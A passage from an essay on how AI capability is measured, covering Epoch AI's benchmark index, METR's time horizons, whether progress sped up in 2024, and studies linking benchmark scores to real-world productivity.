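To meet Borsboom's standard, researchers would need to find the part of a model responsible for an ability and show that changing it changes the scores. Freiesleben notes that researchers have found such parts for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. He also considers a weaker version, in which an ability is just a pattern of behaviour, but this doesn't help because behaviour on one test is only correlated with behaviour on another and doesn't cause it.

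Borsboom mainly objects to networks because few psychological terms have a unique place in one. Freiesleben replies that psychologists can't easily give the same people hundreds of tests, while AI researchers can run any number of benchmarks on the same models, so their networks can be much richer. This is true, but more tests help only if their results differ. When nearly all benchmarks correlate strongly, many abilities will seem to have the same place in the network, so the objection may be stronger for language models than for people.

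### Two valid tests, two winners

Suppose researchers want to know which of two models is better at mathematics. Their theory predicts that mathematical ability correlates strongly with programming and weakly with trivia. They have two tests, one with short numerical answers and one with written proofs.

| Invented example | Short answers | Written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with programming | 0.75 | 0.72 |
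| Correlation with trivia | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Model A's score | 84% | 51% |
| Model B's score | 76% | 60% |

Both tests fit the theory, but they rank the two models differently. Borsboom's account doesn't settle which model is better either. If researchers found a mechanism for mathematical reasoning inside each model, and both scores fell when they switched it off, this would show only that both tests are valid. Model A may be better at calculation and Model B at long arguments. Mathematical ability includes both, and neither account gives the exact weight each should have.

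Trusting the test with the higher loading on the mathematics factor would make the choice depend on which other tests are in the analysis. Adding three more short-answer tests would shift the factor towards whatever short-answer tests have in common and lower the proof test's loading, even though the proof test itself hadn't changed.

Another option is to report separate mathematics scores for calculation and proof. This is more useful to anyone who needs only one of those skills. But someone who wants a single ranking for mathematics would still have to decide how much each skill counts.

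The same problem affects the size of a gain. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, for example, looks modest on Epoch's index and large on the time horizon. If the theory predicts only how models should rank, it can't show which description is right, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change their order. It could still rule out some proxies, such as a trivia quiz as a measure of mathematics. Researchers can then repeat their analysis with each remaining proxy and see whether the conclusion changes.

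## Does a larger number mean proportionally more capability?

Which comparisons between numbers are valid depends on their scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An *interval* scale also has equal steps, like degrees Celsius. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A *ratio* scale, such as weight, starts from a true zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another.

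| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| The new model is better than the old one | Ordinal |
| Progress is speeding up, or this release was an unusually big step | Interval |
| The new model is twice as capable, or capability is growing exponentially | Ratio |

If the only thing known about a measure is that better models score higher, its scores can rank models but can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down. Suppose three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 30, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots gives about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and progress seems to slow down. All three sets of scores put the models in the same order, so they are equally consistent with what is known about the measure.

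In his August 2026 essay, Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. He accepts that people can sometimes compare large gaps without a unit. For example, the United States is clearly closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, but nobody could say whether the gap with North Korea is five times as large or fifty.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into an index

The equation behind Epoch's index is

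score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores σ(0), which is 50%. The slope *α* is steeper when the benchmark's problems are closer in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from solving a few of them to solving most.

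Researchers know only the scores, so they have to work backwards:

*C* − *D* = (1/*α*) log(score / (1 − score))

With a slope of 1, three scores give these distances:

| Score | Calculation | Distance from the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | log(0.27 / 0.73) | −1 |
| 50% | log(0.50 / 0.50) | 0 |
| 88% | log(0.88 / 0.12) | +2 |

This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 1. Its ability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it 1 unit above model A. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, the same scores would put B only half a unit ahead.

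A computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the index. It adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the questions, and uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort.

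The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The original paper set the zero and unit by giving one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, but on the published index it has 150. A model at 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one at 100. Equal differences in capability on one scale are still equal on the other, just as equal rises in temperature in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit.

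### The assumed curve sets the distances

The *link function* σ turns the difference between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI chose an S-shaped curve for much the same reason as Kearns, since scores have to flatten near 0% and 100%, but other curves flatten there too.

*A Rosetta Stone* also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The next table takes the gain from 27% to 50% as 1 and shows how large two other gains on the same benchmark would be:

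| Gain | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The two versions fit the real scores almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation, and predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The data therefore can't show whether the last seven points are worth as much as the first 23 or less than a third as much.

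Lewis considers this a minor problem for the long-run trend. A different curve would change the distance between two neighbouring models but leave the trend much the same. He is more worried about the assumption that benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

The stricter assumption of the *Rasch model*, that every question has the same slope, would make the steps equal. One more unit of ability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. Chess ratings are similar because a lead of 100 points gives the same odds of winning at any level. Being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning, but someone with twice the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics. Even if researchers could find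 enough questions with equal slopes, they would have an interval scale for answering those questions and still wouldn't know how it relates to mathematical ability.

People's impressions don't settle the question either. *A Rosetta Stone* notes that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But its own estimates were 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, which makes the second step about 1.6 times as large. People may have got used to the improvement gradually, because they saw many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimates for older models may also be inaccurate, because they rest on few scores.

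### How METR turns successes into minutes

METR's equation has the same form:

P(success) = σ(*α*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes skilled people, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *α* determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *α* is 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, so that each doubling of *t* adds 1 to its logarithm. The model should then complete about 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

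METR uses the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the time people take on a task in place of difficulty. Epoch has to estimate difficulty from the models' own scores, but METR gets it by timing people, so its result is a length of time, which is easy to understand.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes a few seconds, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and the longest task takes 30 hours. METR timed more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Most of these people were outside professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times.

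METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For attempts of 10, 20 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 25 minutes and the ordinary average is 37. METR found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better.

Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look too short, because people failed many of them more than half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's current 228 tasks have no usable timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Short tasks look too long, because in recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

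The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR gave outside contractors some real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

An error of this kind doesn't necessarily affect the trend. If METR had timed people who were ten times faster at every task, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but horizons would still double just as often. The trend changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. This may have happened when METR repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, whose task times are engineers' estimates rather than measurements. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR found that the engineers had underestimated the time needed for the easiest problems by more than for the hard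 ones, which made weaker models' horizons too short and made progress look faster than it was.

### One release, two sizes

Because the equation uses log *h*, a steady rise in ability on this scale corresponds to an exponential rise in minutes. If log₂ *h* rises by one each year, from 5 to 8, the horizon doubles each year, from 32 minutes to 64, 128 and 256.

The same conversion connects Epoch's straight line with METR's exponential curve, so the two graphs show much the same data with different vertical axes. *A Rosetta Stone* found that capability on its index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). Each additional unit of capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long. At the paper's average rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The pattern also appears in METR's raw results, where Lewis calculated that each extra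 6 percentage points of success corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

On a logarithmic scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) is log₂(719/293), or 1.3 doublings. If GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, the horizon doubled roughly 13 times from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 added about a tenth to that progress.

Measured in minutes, however, the gain was 426, more than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. If capability were proportional to minutes, a version update released ten weeks later would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks this is absurd, and therefore argues that capability can't be proportional to the time horizon.

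The example is somewhat extreme, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and horizons this long are very uncertain. Measured by the length of task each model completes 80% of the time, the step was only 40% as large as everything before it. But any quantity that more than doubles with each step will eventually produce a step larger than everything before it. Lewis finds another such step between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, where the horizons are more precise.

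He suggests that the exponential trend comes from the time people need for tasks, not from AI. That time tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder. A mathematics student might solve in an hour a problem that would take an untrained person weeks of study, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. Completion times on psychological tests also tend to differ between people by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. If he is right, steady AI progress will look exponential when it is measured by how long the tasks take people.

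METR's time horizons measure human working time on a ratio scale, so 719 minutes is about two and a half times 293. The timings don't support the further claim that a model with the longer horizon is two and a half times as capable. A defender of the time horizon could reply that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a task that takes twice as long is worth roughly twice as much. That is a reasonable argument for using minutes to measure the work a model could replace, if the model can do such work outside the test, but it doesn't make minutes a measure of skill.

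### Is each doubling the same step?

Plotting time horizons on a logarithmic scale avoids the absurd result, but it assumes that every doubling is an equal improvement. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* *f*(log *t*)

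Here *p* is the chance of success, *a* is the AI model's ability and *b* is a slope shared by all the models. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It must rise with time, but it can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others.

Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve relating task length to difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 5. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted success on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures used. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era.

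Their analysis also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore measure models' ability on its tasks better than they measure time in minutes. A step in that ability is still a step in the odds of success, so it depends on the S-shaped curve, as Epoch's steps do.

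The flat stretch could also make it harder to infer human times from AI results. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' performance and then converts it to human time, so that new benchmarks don't need new studies of people. If a 5-minute task and a 20-minute task are about equally hard for models, their estimated difficulty is little help in telling which one takes people longer.

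Nobody knows what the curve looks like for tasks longer than METR's current ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect another straight stretch. A jump from one day to ten could be easy, like the jump from 3 minutes to 30, or much harder than any before it.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

*A Rosetta Stone* looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the best models' capabilities and computing the date where they meet, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. METR's data also suggested a change in 2024, from doubling about every seven months to doubling about every four.

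The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that set a record on Epoch's scale after October 2024 was of this type. The dates don't match perfectly, since OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, about five months after April 2024.

Another explanation, from Lewis, is that the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. In Epoch's data, benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply.

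Epoch's equation should allow for this, because it divides by the slope when it converts a score into capability. But the correction works only if the estimated slopes are right and every benchmark has the same kind of S-shaped curve. The fitting method includes a penalty that pulls the slopes towards zero. Lewis finds that newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as older ones when the slopes are fitted without this penalty. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 and the fit gives it 1.5, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as 0.67 units of capability instead of 0.5, so progress looks a third faster than it was.

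The new benchmarks may also have changed what the index measures. If reasoning tests now make up more of the index, a model that is unusually good at reasoning will rise faster than its other abilities justify.

METR's tasks could have a similar flaw. About a quarter of them are single steps that take people less than a minute, and most of the rest take several steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 20-step task 0.9²⁰ of the time, or 12%. Raising its success rate per step to 95% would raise that to 36%. An improvement of five points on short tasks can therefore mean an improvement of 24 points on long ones. Progress would seem to speed up as models finished with the short tasks and moved on to the long ones, and they did so at around the time of the apparent acceleration.

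METR's equation has a separate slope for each model but not for each kind of task, so it can't correct for this. Lewis points to an odd result that fits his explanation. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. Those failures had flattened the fitted curve, and without them the curve is steeper and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

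Epoch's checks answer some of these doubts but not the main one:

| Check in *A Rosetta Stone* | Result | Does it test Lewis's explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Include models from before 2023 | Speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024 | No, the newer benchmarks are still there |
| Drop benchmarks at random, 100 times | Typical rate of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all of them | Hardly, because the mix of old and new stays about the same |
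| Compare benchmarks that companies report with ones they don't | Models only 0.12 units higher on the first kind, which could be chance | No, this tests whether companies train for particular benchmarks |
| Simulate steady progress | The method wrongly found a speed-up 38% of the time on average | No, but it shows that noise alone can produce one |

The false alarms are a problem even without Lewis's argument. The measured speed-up of 1.95 times was also just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for their main test.

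Epoch later looked for the same speed-up in other measures and found it in METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Lewis thinks this pattern supports his view, because WeirdML has a fairly gentle slope and, as a single benchmark, had no change of tests partway through. The mathematics index mixes one older benchmark with several newer and steeper ones. Lewis admits he may be seeing what he wants to see, and one benchmark without a speed-up is weak evidence.

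Agreement between Epoch's index and METR's time horizon is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. Both would show a false acceleration if they had switched to more discriminating tests at about the same time. Epoch's current index includes METR's time horizons as a benchmark, although the version in the original paper did not.

Researchers could test Lewis's explanation directly with a simulation in which capability rises steadily but the benchmarks are about 1.5 or 2 times steeper from 2024. They would then see whether Epoch's method shows an acceleration. They could also give models from before and after 2024 the same wide range of questions and estimate a slope for each question. The bend should then shrink or disappear if it comes from joining different tests together. The equivalent for METR's tasks would be to leave out those that take under a minute, or to give them their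 own slope. When METR left them out, horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than over the whole period since 2019. Either explanation could produce a difference of that size.

Even with better data, there may be no single answer to whether AI progress sped up. Reasoning models could have improved very quickly at mathematics and programming while other abilities improved at the old rate. The answer would then depend on how much weight the overall measure gives to reasoning. For now, there is fairly good evidence that progress sped up on the kinds of tasks these tests contain, but much weaker evidence that general capability began to grow about twice as fast in 2024.

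### Do natural units solve the problem?

Lizka Vaintrob makes a narrower objection to benchmarks that collect many problems and report the share a model solves. Their designers choose how many problems to include at each level of difficulty, so the same improvement in ability can raise the score a lot in one part of the scale and only a little in another. A rise of 20 percentage points on a set of 300 mathematics problems means that a model solved 60 more. It might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so Vaintrob advises against extending trend lines on graphs of these scores or reading a bend as a change in the speed of progress.

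Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily cancel out their distortions, because researchers build them for similar reasons and test them on the same models. Vaintrob suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

But Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures in natural units, such as time horizons, the profit an AI agent makes, or how much faster people work with AI. Lewis extends the objection to time horizons as well. Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support both views. Human time predicts difficulty for AI well across METR's tasks overall, which an arbitrary unit would not do, but the flat stretch shows that even a natural unit can measure ability unevenly.

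### What happened with thermometers

Early thermometers had some of the same problems. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people wanted to measure, just as benchmarks fail when models score close to 0% or 100%. Neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could agree on which of two baths was hotter while disagreeing about whether a third was exactly halfway between them. Scientists couldn't check which thermometer was right, because they had no other way to measure temperature.

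Scientists solved this problem for temperature by improving the theory and the instruments together. Thermodynamics eventually gave them a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular liquid, with equal steps and a true zero. Lewis thinks something similar could happen with AI. Researchers can test a model as often as they like, or disable parts of it and test it again, which they can't do with people. Some fairly reliable laws also describe how language models' errors in predicting text fall as developers use more computing power.

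Early thermometers differed by small amounts, but AI progress looks linear on Epoch's index and exponential in METR's minutes. Early scientists also had fixed points, since ice melts and water boils at nearly the same temperatures everywhere under the same pressure. AI researchers have no task whose difficulty everyone agrees on. They tend to choose benchmarks that separate current models, so the scale changes as capability does. Human working time is the closest thing to an outside standard, but the same bug can take 5 minutes or 81 to fix, depending on who fixes it.

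## Which measures predict useful work?

Researchers can test whether a proxy predicts useful work by running a *criterion study*. They choose an outcome that people care about, such as the share of a model's tax returns that an accountant accepts without corrections. They record each model's score on the proxy before they know the outcome, because someone who already knows the outcomes could search through many benchmarks for one that happens to match. They then estimate how scores relate to outcomes in some of the models and check whether the relationship holds for the others.

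Few such studies exist for AI models. People have to use a model at work for months before the outcome is clear, and by then its developer has usually replaced it. There are also few models to compare. Suppose a researcher has five models and finds a correlation of *r* = 0.8 between their scores and the outcome. The usual 95% interval comes from

*z* = ½ log((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3)

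where *n* is the number of models. Here *z* is 1.10 ± 1.39, which converts back to a correlation anywhere between −0.28 and 0.99. With 30 models, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.90. But scores and economic outcomes have both risen over time, so a proxy also has to predict the outcome better than a model's release date does.

Most of the evidence is therefore less direct. Many studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. These studies can show that a high-scoring model didn't bring the expected benefit, but not how much more a model scoring ten points higher would help.

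### Would a project accept the code?

Code that passes the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified would also have to satisfy the maintainers on a real project, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 solutions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them which solutions came from a model.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could reasonably reach, so it divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

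METR's counts imply that about 56% of the models' solutions passed the tests, while the maintainers would have accepted about 21%, or 32% after the adjustment. On average, the adjusted acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rates. Some rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke something else or didn't fix the bug.

The tests can also miss differences between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

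METR assumed that maintainers would reject any solution that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct code, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. But METR checked 27 tasks and found the problem in only one, and correcting for it made little difference.

A more important limitation is that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But the gap does show that a model that scores 60% can't necessarily resolve 60% of a project's issues to the maintainers' satisfaction.

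### Does AI save developers time?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The best models of the time could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

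The benchmark and the trial measure different things. SWE-bench doesn't measure the time a developer spends explaining the task to the model, reading its code and fixing its mistakes. Someone who knows a project well may be able to write the change faster without the model.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
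|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 people from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new people | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helps most, and METR believes the true time saving is larger. This problem will get worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

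Asking developers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

### A company that doubled its output

Company records cover far more work than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it.

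The data cover 802 developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To estimate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

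Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

There is little sign that developers split one change into several to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target.

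But the meaning of a merged pull request changed. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues had no data on defects or on how easy the code will be to maintain. The count of merged pull requests can't show whether the company was getting twice as much useful software or accepting changes with less scrutiny.

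### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI further, to releases of new software versions. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for agents that write code alongside the developer.

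| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding the two effects gives the paper's 30% increase in releases. The paper's 180% increase in commits also includes commits by agents that work on their own. These agents can't publish releases themselves, so the 30% leaves out any releases they contributed to indirectly. Without these agents, commits still rise by about 140%, far more than releases.

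Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *g* times as much and human effort stays the same, the values they fitted imply that the next stage produces

(0.75*g*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Doubling the output of one stage therefore raises the next by 43% and the one after that by 25%. Even an unlimited increase in *g* could raise the next stage by only 59%, because people would still have to do their part. They fitted the model to autocomplete, and it predicts gains that are much too small for the middle stages when developers use agents. That makes sense if agents also help with those stages.

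Another possible explanation is that AI writes longer code for the same job. This could account for part of the drop from lines to commits, but not the drop from commits to releases.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use, either. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, didn't increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not be finding them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

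Demirer et al.'s data also allow a rough test of whether better models lead to more output. The effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on its earliest users' commits was stable while Opus 4 and 4.1 were the leading Claude models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer et al. attribute the increase mainly to the better model. He et al. are more cautious about this kind of evidence. When they tested a made-up model release dated August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, because developers were using AI more every month anyway.

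### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet but no language models. Participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

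Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people succeeded, the models could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The smaller steps are more informative. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. In a combined analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models would raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out the possibility of no benefit.

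Some of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants also had trouble getting accurate answers from them, as members of the public did in the study of medical advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

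Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on relevant biology benchmarks, so the trial can't show whether a model with a lower score would have helped less. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

### Tests built from paid work

Another approach is to build a benchmark from tasks that people are paid to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. Within these sectors, it includes 44 occupations that are done mostly on computers and have the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and the result might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

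For 220 of the tasks, other professionals chose the better of two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert. When the benchmark came out in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The judgements are partly subjective, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Graders may also have recognised some models by their style.

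A model that matches experts on GDPval may not be able to do their jobs. Its task instructions contain all the necessary background, which employees often have to find themselves, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of it. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that require talking to other people or using a company's own software.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure how far AI can automate remote work, which is different from how often its work matches an expert's. A model's work can be better than that of an expert who did badly and still contain a mistake that makes it unusable, or it can be worse than the expert's and still be good enough for the client. A model that matches experts half the time could therefore automate much more or much less than half the work.

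A model can still be useful if it can't fully automate a task. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking a model's attempt takes one hour, and half the attempts are usable. If the expert tries the model first and redoes the failures, each task will take an average of 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, which saves more than a third of the expert's time. Researchers could accurately describe this result as a large productivity gain or as evidence that the model can't work unsupervised.

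### Revenue and adoption as proxies

A company's AI revenue, or its number of AI users, can also serve as a proxy for useful work. The main argument for these measures is that customers judge a product on their own work and have a reason to stop paying if it doesn't help. No researcher has to choose the tasks or decide how much each one counts. Revenue also reflects qualities that benchmarks tend to miss, such as whether a tool is reliable and fits into the working day.

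But revenue depends on more than what a model can do. If a developer halves its prices and customers use its model twice as much, revenue stays the same even though the model does twice the work. A shortage of chips can limit sales while demand is growing. A developer can lose customers to a rival without its own model getting worse, or keep them out of habit after a better model appears.

Spending on AI tools can grow much faster than output, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Estimating the growth in output from spending would have overstated it by a factor of more than ten. The company set no limit on developers' use of the tool, so the gap may be smaller where budgets are tight.

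Adoption rates can also be misleading. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Many of those functions may replace ones that programmers would have written themselves. Some people also use AI because their employer requires it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it, so its adoption rate partly reflects a management decision.

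Even people's free choice to use AI doesn't prove that it's useful. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI would save them time when it was slowing them down, and people with that belief might well pay for it. The developers who later turned down work without AI clearly valued it, but one reason they gave was that working without it had become unpleasant, and making work more pleasant is a real benefit but a different one from getting more done.

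Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption and economic growth lagging indicators, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Low revenue may therefore mean only that customers haven't yet changed how they work.

Revenue is the better measure for an investor who wants to know what customers will pay for. Direct testing is better for someone who wants to know what a new model can do, because the model's effect on sales will come later and be hard to separate from everything else that affects sales.

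### Invalid proxy or bottleneck?

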